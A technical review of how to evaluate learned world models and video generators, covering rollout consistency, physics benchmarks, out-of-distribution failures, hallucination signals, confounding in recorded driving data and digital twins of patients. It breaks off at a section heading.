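A model can predict recorded sequences accurately without learning what causes the changes in them. For example, it could predict where a braking car will stop by continuing the slowdown of the last few frames. This shortcut works on most roads, but gives the wrong stopping distance if the car then reaches a patch of ice. A forecast can rely on such shortcuts when conditions are familiar, but projections often concern conditions in which they fail. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) uses the term "visual conflation" for a related mistake, taking realistic video as a sign that a model has captured the dynamics.

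### What common measures miss

Pixel error is the average squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one. It gives little weight to small objects and can even favour predictions that leave them out. Suppose the cyclist covers *n* pixels, each differing in brightness from the road by *c*. A frame with no cyclist adds *nc*² to the total squared error. A frame that shows the cyclist just beside the true position adds 2*nc*², because it is wrong in both places. Yet the second frame is far more useful to a car deciding whether to overtake.

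The Fréchet video distance compares whole collections of clips. A pretrained network turns each clip into a list of features, and the software compares the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of the real and generated collections:

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

*Physics-IQ Verified* notes that the generated clips are not paired with the real clips they should resemble. Suppose a test set has 500 clips of braking and 500 of overtaking, and a model generates a perfect overtaking clip for every braking command and a perfect braking clip for every overtaking command. The generated collection would match the real one, so the distance between them would be zero. Driving models can likewise produce good-looking video and still respond badly to steering.

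Task reward measures whether an agent succeeds, which depends on the policy and on corrections from new observations as well as on the model. A probe tests the model more directly. It is a small network trained to predict a physical quantity, such as speed, from the latent state. If the probe succeeds, the latent state contains that information, but the dynamics model may still update the state incorrectly.

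Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed these gaps with an exact simulator of CartPole, a task in which a cart moves along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. When they added noise to the simulator's transitions, the rollouts and the reward got worse, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly. When they added noise to the encoder instead, the rollouts no longer agreed with the encoded observations, but the probes stayed accurate and the reward could stay high.

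### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. With *F* for the dynamics model, *z* for the latent state and *s* for the true state, they are

$$F(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1},\qquad z_t=z'_{t'}\ \Rightarrow\ s_t=s'_{t'}$$

The first condition requires that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as encoding the next observation. The second requires that different states have different latent states, because otherwise an encoder that maps every state to the same latent state would count as faithful.

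This standard is strict enough that a model like MuZero, which leaves out whatever has no effect on the score, fails the second condition by design. The definition also assumes an environment without chance, so it would need changes to cover a cyclist who may or may not swerve.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a rollout from the first observation of each recorded episode and feed in the recorded actions. After *H* steps, they compare the predicted latent state *ẑ* with the one that the encoder infers from the real observations. Their measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is

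$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum\|z_H-\hat z_H\|^2}{\sum\|z_H-\bar z_H\|^2}$$

where the sums run over all the episodes and *z̄* is the average latent state. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores 0%. Engineers can compute LRC from recordings alone, without knowing the true state. It says nothing about the second condition, so the paper also uses probes. In tests where the true state was available, LRC had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the accuracy of the physical quantities decoded from the rollouts.

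LRC depends on how varied the test episodes are, so it doesn't limit how large the error can be. Suppose the latent state were just the cyclist's position, and the typical prediction error were 1 m. LRC would be 75% if positions in the test set had a standard deviation of 2 m, and 99% if the standard deviation were 10 m, even though the error is the same.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

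Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: CartPole, swinging up a pendulum, and Reacher, in which a two-part arm moves its tip to a target. They trained four copies of each model on the true state (positions and velocities) and four on images. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes of random actions. The table gives LRC on CartPole after 10 steps, in percent.

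| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| Images | 63.8 | 29.6 | 96.7 |
| Images and true velocities | 37.9 | 80.8 | 99.6 |
| One image at a time | – | 27.7 | 79.4 |
| One image and true velocities | – | 79.5 | 99.3 |

With the true state as input, the models were also fairly consistent after 30 steps, at 81.9%, 83.4% and 99.9%. Their rewards were 871, 878 and 757 out of about 1,000. LeWorldModel comes very close here to solving its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics, although according to the paper's abstract none of the models does so. On these simple tasks, the failures occur mainly in models that work from images.

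DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards when trained on images. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses its value network to estimate the rewards after that, so it can do well even if its model's predictions soon become inaccurate. In the test mentioned earlier, where it had to plan with the dynamics model alone, the versions trained on the true state still scored about 900 on both the pendulum and CartPole, while those trained on images scored only about 550 and 400. On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough, both scored about 950.

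LeWorldModel, by contrast, reached an LRC of 96.7% after 10 steps when working from images, but its reward was only 151. It has no value network, so its planner has to simulate the whole swing, which takes longer than 30 steps. High consistency over a short horizon is therefore not enough for a task that requires planning further ahead.

#### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran two more experiments on CartPole to find the cause. In the first, probes recovered velocities from the image-based models with about 10% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled data, compared with 1–2% for the models that received the true state. In the second, they added the true velocities to the image input, but only for encoding observations, so the dynamics model still had to predict later velocities itself.

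This substantially improved the rollouts of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, whether the models received three images at a time or only one. DreamerV3's rollouts got worse, possibly because the velocities reached its posterior but not its prior. Rewards rose little or not at all. With one image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2's LRC dropped from 79.5% after 10 steps to 5.0% after 30, yet it earned a reward of 865.

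Instead of images, the second experiment used the five numbers of the true state, passed through up to three layers of a fixed, invertible network, which scrambles them without losing information. LeWorldModel solved the task with no layers or one, but not with two or three. So a model can fail even when its input contains all the necessary information, because the encoder also has to learn to unscramble it. A camera scrambles the state in a more complicated way than a few small layers do.

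#### Thirty tasks

To check a wider range of tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined a published TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters, which its developers had trained on 30 tasks with 11 simulated bodies. Across the tasks, they found no detectable relation between reward and LRC after 30 steps (rank correlation −0.11, *p* = 0.56). On most walking tasks, the model earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero.

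This model received the true state as input, so image input isn't the only source of failure. LRC tended to be lower for tasks with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53), and rollouts of walking and hopping bodies went wrong within a few steps. These results come from a single model whose training rewards good actions directly, so they may not apply to models like LeWorldModel, whose planner depends on accurate rollouts.

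### Testing physics in generated video

LRC requires a latent state that the tester can read, and checks against physical quantities require a simulator that outputs them. Video generators rarely provide either. *From Generation to Simulation* examined 163 papers that present world models and found only six whose models let a user query objects' states or physical parameters while the model is running. Most tests of generators therefore have to use the video itself.

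Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) built the best-known such test, Physics-IQ, for *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*. They ran 66 experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, twice each and filmed them from three angles. The video model being tested receives a text description and either a still image or up to three seconds of video, and must generate the next five seconds.

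Four measures compare the result with the recording. One checks where movement happens, another where and when, and a third where and how much. Each of these is an overlap: the area that the two videos share, divided by the area that either covers. The fourth measure is pixel error. *Physics-IQ Verified*, a corrected version of the test, scores each clip by

$$s=\frac14\left[\sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\!\Big(1,\frac{v_k}{r_k}\Big)+\min\!\Big(1,\frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\Big)\right]$$

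where *v* compares the generated clip with the first take of the real experiment and *r* compares the second take with the first. If two real takes overlap by 0.8 and the generated clip overlaps by 0.4, that measure contributes half of its maximum. A score of 100% means that the clip is as close to the recording as a repeat of the experiment was.

*Physics-IQ Verified* found unclear prompts or irrelevant movement in 57.6% of the samples. Some prompts described the experiment wrongly, which made the right answer impossible to generate. The revised prompts, videos and scoring changed the ranking of six generators considerably (Kendall's *τ* = 0.46, where 1 means the same order), and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Sora 2 also scored notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, although no update had been announced.

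VideoPoet had the best score, 29.5%, when the test was new, according to the project page *Physics IQ Benchmark*. SourcePulse's *physics-IQ-benchmark* mentions scores of up to 62.6% on the original scale but doesn't name the model. Scores on the corrected scale are not comparable with these. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super scores 42.7% when it starts from an image and 48.0% from video.

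That paper also improved a smaller generator, Cosmos 3 Nano, by adding tokens that hold a JEPA's forecast of the scene. This raised its score from 37.3% to 43.6% for images and from 46.5% to 49.5% for video. Using the same tokens to choose among ten partly generated clips raised the scores to 45.8% and 52.1%. The paper's highest figures, 51.2% and 55.1%, come from a model that was trained on the same experiments filmed by the centre camera, so they don't measure how well it handles new experiments.

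In a supplement, Motamed (2026) reports that the original rankings broadly agreed with human judgment, particularly when the generators differed a lot in quality. However, the score measures agreement with one recording, so a clip in which a wobbling block falls to the other side would score badly even if its physics were flawless. The test also doesn't vary the action from the same starting scene, so it gives little evidence about projections.

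Checking a physical law directly avoids the first problem. Gao and colleagues did this for eight generators, and their automatic scores agreed with human judgments more closely than a vision-language model's scores did. *Apple-π* (2026) tests whether a model can read an annotated problem, choose the right law and generate the outcome. The best video generator, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, which produce still images, did much better on most parts of the test, especially reading the problem and choosing the law. This suggests that choosing the right law is a different skill from generating motion that obeys it.

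#### Surprise at impossible events

Another test, called violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. A model processes two nearly identical clips, one of which breaks a physical rule, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and being gone when the screen drops. The model's "surprise" is the gap between the latent state it predicted and the encoding of what came next. The model passes if this gap is larger for the impossible clip.

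Garrido and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on Meta's V-JEPA using three collections of clips, IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel. They concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges from training on natural video, without built-in rules. Chen and Zhu likewise describe V-JEPA as evidence that principles such as object permanence (hidden objects continue to exist) can emerge this way.

Passing these tests requires only that the model rank two clips correctly. A model might do this because balls rarely vanish in its training videos, yet be unable to predict how far a ball will roll. The tests also involve no actions. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* tracks newer tests, including IntPhys 2 and MVPBench, and compares models with people. MVPBench pairs videos that differ only slightly but have opposite correct answers to the same question, so it is hard to answer correctly from general appearance.

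### Does DreamerV3 imagine motion without forces?

Physicists distinguish kinematics, which describes motion by position, velocity and acceleration, from dynamics, which explains it by forces, masses and friction. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, propose that world models mostly learn the first. Their test measures how far each step of a rollout departs from a simple extrapolation:

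$$D=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\hat x_{t+1}-\mathrm{kin}(\hat x_t)\big\|^2$$

Here *x̂* is the height and vertical speed of a simulated two-legged walker, and kin continues the motion at constant velocity. The test is whether *D* changes when the physical conditions change. A low *D* is not a sign of quality, since a model that only extrapolated at constant velocity would score zero.

Schäfer and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to walk at normal friction. They then varied the friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times the normal value and compared the model's 64-step rollouts with simulator runs under the same policy. The walker failed on slippery ground, where its reward fell from about 650 at half the normal friction to about 200 at a tenth. In the simulator, *D* rose by about 16% each time the friction halved (slope on a logarithmic scale −0.220, 95% interval −0.301 to −0.142). The model's rollouts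 showed no detectable response to friction (slope −0.009, interval −0.096 to 0.082), but they did respond when the team added noise to the joint positions.

A model trained on only one level of friction has little basis for predicting the effects of others, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another copy on the full range. Its rollouts still showed no detectable response to friction, with a slope of −0.026, compared with −0.114 in the simulator. But the interval for the difference between these slopes includes zero, so this control is inconclusive.

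The model also received only five observations before each rollout, covering less than one cycle of the walker's gait. Those observations may not have revealed the friction, in which case no model could have predicted its effects. The same problem arises for a car's software if nothing it has recorded shows that the road is icy. Giving the model more observations, or the friction value itself, would show whether it lacks the information or can't use it.

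The word "kinematic" also only partly fits the results. The imagined motion departed from constant velocity about 180 times as much as real motion over 16 steps, and 30 times as much over 64, so DreamerV3 was not just extrapolating at constant velocity. Much of the departure came in the first step or two, and the motion was smooth after that. The real walker's motion had sharp jolts when its feet hit the ground. The experiment supports the narrower claim that this model's rollouts lacked the effects of contact and friction. It covers one simulated body and one type of model.

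### The orbit experiments

Planetary motion allows a cleaner test, because two different kinds of knowledge lead to accurate predictions. Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its path. Newton explained the ellipses by a force *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Only the force law also lets us predict how a spacecraft will move when it fires its engine, and projections require this kind of prediction.

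In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions in new systems with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

An "inductive bias probe" tests what a network has learned by training it further on small data sets whose answers depend only on the true state, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that already represents the state should use it to extrapolate to new orbits. In 100 such trials, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states.

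Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not include distance. The search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true state as input.

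One part of the force test was probably too hard. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, so the mass is almost impossible to infer from positions. In our solar system, Jupiter displaces the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), while the experiment recorded positions in bins 0.014 units wide. The difficulty of inferring mass doesn't explain why the formulas got the effect of distance wrong, since distance can be calculated from the positions.

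Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves chose legal next moves at least about 90% of the time. When the team trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but kept the information its original task required, so the wrong board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The transformer's score on the probe for treating identical boards alike was no better with training on Othello games (0.703) than without it (0.708).

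#### The reply: built-in assumptions

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to design choices and made three changes. The first was to how positions are represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the network had no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a position from its token had an *R*² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances or an inverse-square force. Using fewer bins helped, as did entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

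With ordinary numbers, errors can build up, and in rollouts the simulated planets often crashed into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With both changes, the network predicted better than the original design, but it still represented ellipses rather than forces.

The third change limited how far back the network could look. For short time steps Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

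$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+\Delta t^2\,\frac{F(r_t)}{m}$$

The first two terms continue the motion at constant velocity, and the last adds the effect of the force on a planet of mass *m*. To predict the third position from only two, a network has to compute that last term or something equivalent, whereas a network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them instead.

The probes confirmed this. When the network's input was two positions, they recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The 100-position network also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Here, choosing a model by its prediction error would select the one that represents forces less accurately.

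The two papers are largely compatible. Vafa and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can predict accurately without learning the law, and Liu and colleagues showed that a few simple assumptions can lead a network to it. But Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network. Probes can't establish which information a network will use for a new task, which is why Vafa and colleagues designed their test. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting, with one time step and a fixed gravitational strength. They speculate that a network that represents forces would do better outside its training data.

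Their third change is also hard to copy in traffic, because it relies on a planet's two most recent positions determining its next one. A car's model needs a longer memory to keep track of a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, and that memory can also let it learn shortcuts. Nobody knows an equivalent of Newton's law for the cyclist's decisions that the model could learn.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

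A network with a single task can rely on shortcuts, but this should become harder as the range of tasks grows. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents need world models*. They show that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, its policy must contain a model of how its environment responds to actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that this formalises one side of an old debate. On the other side, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need such models.

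The theorem is consistent with the near-zero correlation across 30 tasks. It applies to the whole agent, so knowledge of the dynamics may be spread across the policy and value networks rather than stored in the part that engineers call the dynamics model. The 30 fixed tasks also cover far fewer goals than the theorem assumes.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices, and a simplified example shows how precise the result can be. Suppose a mug slips from a robot's gripper with probability *p*. The robot can choose between two goals for the next *n* grasps: the mug slips at most *k* times, or it slips more than *k* times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so the value of *k* at which its choice changes reveals its estimate of *p*. But when *k* is close to the expected number of slips, both goals are about equally likely and a wrong choice costs little. Good performance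 therefore determines *p* only to within roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If *p* is 20%, this is about 13 percentage points for goals that involve 10 grasps and 4 points for goals that involve 100. Even 4 points is a lot for a long rollout. With a discount of 0.99, a 4-point error at every step could put a policy's estimated value off by up to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, by Lobel and Parr's improved simulation lemma.

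The relative error is larger for rare events. If the mug slips once in 1,000 grasps, goals that involve 100 grasps determine the probability only to within about 0.3 percentage points, three times the probability itself. A robot could therefore be very capable by this standard and still have no useful estimate of how often it will drop something.

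## Conditions and actions missing from the training data

A model that has learned the recorded dynamics can still fail in cases the recordings do not cover. The scene may be unfamiliar, such as a street where snow hides the lane markings or, for a weather model, a heatwave hotter than any on record. The scene may be familiar but the action untried, such as overtaking a cyclist on a narrow bridge where every recorded driver waited. Or both may be familiar but the action may have a different effect, as when the usual pressure on the brake pedal does not stop a car on invisible ice.

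In symbols, the training data contain each pair of state and action with some probability, and the dynamics *P* determine what follows:

$$p(s,a)=p(s)\,p(a\mid s),\qquad s'\sim P(s'\mid s,a)$$

An unfamiliar scene has a low *p*(*s*), an untried action has a low *p*(*a* | *s*), and changed rules replace *P*. The difference affects how early the car's software can notice a problem. It can compare a camera image with the training images before choosing an action, and a planned action with the recorded ones before carrying it out. It may detect changed rules only after the car has acted and the result differs from the prediction. Strictly speaking, ice is part of the state, so for a car that could detect ice, the icy road would be an unfamiliar scene rather than a change in the rules.

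### New colours in a familiar task

Even small changes to a scene can cause problems for a learned world model. In May 2026, Maes and colleagues used their stable-worldmodel platform to test planning on the block-pushing task Push-T. The planner received images of the current scene and the goal, and had 50 steps to reach the goal. The goal image came from 25 steps later in the same recording. The table gives success rates in percent for LeWorldModel, for PLDM (another JEPA) and for DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a frozen, pretrained image encoder.

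| Test condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and goals from expert recordings | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Starts and goals from random movements | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Random movements, agent in a new colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Random movements, block in a new colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Random movements, background in a new colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Random movements, agent in a new shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |

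The drop between the first two rows involves no change in appearance. All three models learned from expert recordings, and random movements leave the agent and the block in positions an expert rarely produces. An earlier version of the benchmark, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), reports an even larger drop for DINO-WM, from 94% to 12%.

Changing the colours then cut LeWorldModel's success rate from about half to 12% or 6%, although the physics of the task stayed the same. The expert rates come from 50 trials each. If the rates for new colours do too, their standard errors are at most about 6 points, far too small to explain the drops. LeWorldModel still did well on backgrounds close to the original white. It also did well on green ones, probably because the normal scene contains a green target marker. It mostly failed on red, blue and purple backgrounds. Maes and colleagues suspect that the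 model relies on particular colour contrasts. The colours never varied in training, so nothing discouraged this.

The size of the prediction error did little to predict whether an attempt would fail. In 256 trials at each of four levels of unfamiliarity, the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. Even when the average error is small, the model can be wrong about the one detail that the plan depends on.

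Two obvious remedies are to vary the colours in the training data and to change what the encoder learns. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) compares them on a maze task with five kinds of background change. Ordinary DINO-WM lost 21.5% of its success rate on average. Randomising the backgrounds in 40% of the training data reduced the average loss to 7.8%, but this version still lost 17% and 22% on the two largest colour changes. A model with a different training objective for its latent states lost nothing on average, though its success rate before the background changes was slightly lower, at 78% against 80%.

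The best design also depends on the task. When *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested models on moving a cube with a robot arm, DINO-WM and a model that represents each object separately stayed close to their normal success rates under every change tested. LeWorldModel still worked with new colours and sizes of the cube, but a new background colour or camera angle brought its success rate close to the 48% that random actions achieve.

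### Hallucination in 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that missing data is the main cause of hallucination, by which they mean a rollout that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games. Every recording includes the actions and rewards, and every task has a working simulator, so they can check predictions and collect more data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on Dreamer 4's design, on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

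They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual:** The encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. Given a maze with a new layout, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** The prediction hardly depends on the action. To test for this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among the examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
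- **Scene-diverging:** Something impossible happens during the rollout. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has left the field jumps back into play.

#### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or further training. For the first, the software decodes a predicted latent state *ẑ* into an image, encodes the image again and measures the difference:

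$$u_r=\|\hat z-E(D(\hat z))\|$$

Here *E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder. Decoding a latent state and encoding it again should leave it almost unchanged if it is similar to those in the training data. The second signal, flow instability, measures how much the estimate of the clean latent state still changes between the later denoising steps. The third is the variance between predictions that start from different random noise. All three tend to rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change in the latent state between consecutive frames.

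They tested the signals on 9,000 unseen 24-frame sequences from the training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so a high value usually meant a poor rollout. They also tested how well each signal identifies the tasks in which the model fails. The table gives the probability that a task with the failure scores higher than a task without it, where 0.5 is chance.

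| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip difference | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between predictions | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals are clearly useful for finding tasks in which the model ignores the actions. For finding bad rollouts, they are hardly better than the amount of motion alone, which scores higher than the round-trip difference. This may be partly because of how a bad rollout is defined. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves, so the amount of motion helps determine which rollouts count as bad. Dividing the signals by motion would then improve their scores too. Without this division, flow instability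 scores only 0.854.

In the last two rows, distance to the training data predicts failures noticeably less well than the warning signals do, and the number of frames for a task predicts almost nothing. Lack of coverage is therefore probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, distance should predict failures about as well as the warning signals. Both measures of coverage are crude, though, since a thousand frames cover a larger share of what a pendulum can do than of a large maze.

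#### New images and new actions

The evidence that training data matters is strongest for perception. Hansen and Wang measure the quality of rebuilt images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared error falls tenfold. Their encoder and decoder scored 38.3 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten new ones, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 1% of the brightness range to about 14%.

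Wan 2.1, an encoder and decoder pair trained on a much larger and more varied set of videos, scored 36.5 dB on the familiar tasks and 36.6 dB on the new ones. It has about the same number of parameters and the same latent state size as Hansen and Wang's pair, so the difference probably comes mostly from the data. After further training on the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's pair reached 38.0 dB on them.

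The original training data were also very uneven. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of the total, and the 20 with the fewest made up only 0.7%. When the team continued training but sampled every task equally often, rollouts improved by an average of 0.88 dB, or about 18% less squared error, and all three warning signals fell. Continuing without equal sampling had almost no effect on the quality of the rebuilt images.

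For the ten new tasks, the team compared several ways of collecting 50 recordings per task for further training. In one, called curiosity, the model simulates many possible action sequences and the agent carries out the one with the strongest hallucination signal, so the recordings come from situations the model handles badly. The team then used each retrained model for planning and scored the results from 0 to 1.

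| Recordings used for further training | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Random actions without any model scored 0.118. Curiosity closed more than half of the gap between the model without further training and the one trained on expert recordings. Each score averages only three attempts per task, so the difference between 0.325 and 0.362 may be due to chance.

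In the table, training on recordings in which the agent did nothing or acted at random raised image quality from 17.2 to about 35 decibels but made planning worse. The recordings showed the scenes, but rarely with the actions that a good plan needs. Similarly, a model trained on a million kilometres of cautious driving could produce excellent images of every street but poor projections of emergency manoeuvres.

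Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their results support this for perception and, to a lesser degree, for the effects of actions. But the *JEPA-Bisim* results show that changing the training objective can remove errors that more varied data only reduced. Hansen and Wang also note that their findings may not carry over to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors. Their data collection is another limitation, because they deliberately added random noise to the actions of expert policies, skipped some actions and reversed others. Recordings of people driving or of doctors treating patients contain no such experiments, which creates a problem that coverage alone can't solve.

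### Why full coverage can still give the wrong answer

People choose their actions to suit the situation. If the recordings leave out part of the situation, a model can mistake the effects of the missing part for the effects of the action. Statisticians call this confounding.

Suppose that 80% of stops happen on dry roads and 20% on ice. On dry roads, 1% of hard stops and 5% of gentle stops end in a crash. On ice, hard braking makes the car slide, and the rates are 60% and 30%. Drivers know this, so they brake hard in 90% of stops on dry roads but only 10% of stops on ice. In 10,000 recorded stops, this gives:

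| Road and braking | Stops | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hard | 7,200 | 72 |
| Dry, gentle | 800 | 40 |
| Icy, hard | 200 | 120 |
| Icy, gentle | 1,800 | 540 |

A model that can't detect ice learns only the overall crash rate for each action. Drivers crashed in 192 of 7,400 stops with hard braking (2.6%) and 580 of 2,600 with gentle braking (22.3%). Hard braking looks more than eight times safer, mainly because drivers did it on dry roads.

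To project what would happen if every driver braked hard, one has to apply the crash rates for hard braking to the actual mix of roads:

$$P(\text{crash}\mid do(\text{hard}))=0.8\times0.01+0.2\times0.60=12.8\%$$
$$P(\text{crash}\mid do(\text{gentle}))=0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.30=10.0\%$$

The *do* means that someone sets the action regardless of the situation. By this measure, gentle braking is slightly safer. A company that trusted the model and programmed its cars always to brake hard would expect a crash rate of 2.6% and get 12.8%. The human drivers' rate was 7.7%, because they took the ice into account. With an ice sensor, a car could brake hard on dry roads and gently on icy ones, which would lower the rate to 6.8%.

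More recordings of the same kind would not help. The data already contain every action on every type of road, and ten times as many stops would give the same 2.6% and 22.3%, only more precisely. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves the general result that two environments can produce identical recordings and still respond differently to an action. This can happen because nobody tried the action or because the recordings omit something that influences both the action and the outcome.

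The example also illustrates the first case. If no driver had ever braked hard on ice, the crash rate for hard braking on ice could be anything from 0% to 100%, even if a sensor had recorded the ice. The average crash rate for hard braking could then be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. Knowledge of tyres and ice might narrow this range, but the recordings could not.

Robot demonstrations cause a similar problem. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a skilled operator chooses actions that fit the scene and the goal, so a model can predict the usual outcome correctly without using the command. It recommends recording failed actions and different actions from the same starting point, and testing models by changing one action while keeping the start fixed. Actions inferred from unlabelled video can also encode other changes in the scene, as in the earlier street example.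 *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) attributes this to a training objective that rewards only prediction.

A model can learn the effects of actions correctly if the recordings contain everything that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Work on planning often assumes this without stating it. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) states it explicitly, as an assumption under which the learned probabilities equal the effects of setting the action. In traffic, the recordings would have to include whatever a driver notices, even a glimpse of frost on the verge.

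Engineers could instead run an experiment on a test track with the same mix of surfaces, tossing a coin before each stop to decide how hard the car brakes, so that braking did not depend on the surface. Because crashes are partly a matter of chance, they would need about 1,000 stops of each kind before the difference of 2.8 points was twice its standard error. The experiment could use dummies and padded barriers, but not pedestrians.

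### Twins of patients

Doctors create the same problem when they give a stronger drug to sicker patients. If the records don't show how sick the patients were, a twin trained on those records may project that the drug does harm. Doctors also can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. For a chronic illness, they can try two drugs in turn, but the patient's condition may have changed by the time they try the second.

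Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, works out which claims about treatments a twin can support. The twin simulates each patient with and without the treatment, and researchers test the simulations at five levels. At Level 0, they check whether the overall distribution of simulated outcomes matches the real one, separately for treated and untreated patients. At Level 1, they check this within subgroups, such as older women with diabetes. At Level 2, they compare each patient's predicted and actual outcomes under the treatment the patient received. At Level 3, they compare the simulated effect of the treatment with the result of a randomised trial or a similarly credible study. At Level 4, they run stress tests, such as simulating a placebo that should have no effect.

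The first three levels would not reveal the braking model's error. The model predicts a crash rate of 2.6% for the cars that braked hard, and 2.6% of them did crash. Its prediction for gentle braking is equally accurate, and the engineers can't check dry and icy roads separately because the data don't distinguish them. Only at Level 3 would they find that the model predicts a crash rate 19.7 percentage points lower for hard braking than for gentle braking, when the true rate is 2.8 points higher. For a patient twin trained on ordinary medical records, the comparison with a randomised trial is therefore the most important of the five levels.

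Without such a trial, trusting a twin's projection for a treatment the patient did not receive means assuming that the twin is about as accurate for that treatment as for the one the patient did receive. Laudy calls this assumption transportability and describes it as indispensable, only partly testable and able to fail without any sign. It is more plausible for two doses of the same drug than for a drug and an operation.

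If the assumption holds, researchers can put a limit on the error in the average effect. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the simulated and real cumulative distributions, and let outcomes lie between *a* and *b*. The error is then at most

$$2\varepsilon(b-a)$$

On a health scale from 0 to 100, an *ε* of 0.05 gives a limit of 10 points. Many useful treatments have smaller effects than that, so a twin can match the real distributions closely without showing whether a treatment works.

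#### Who benefits and who is harmed

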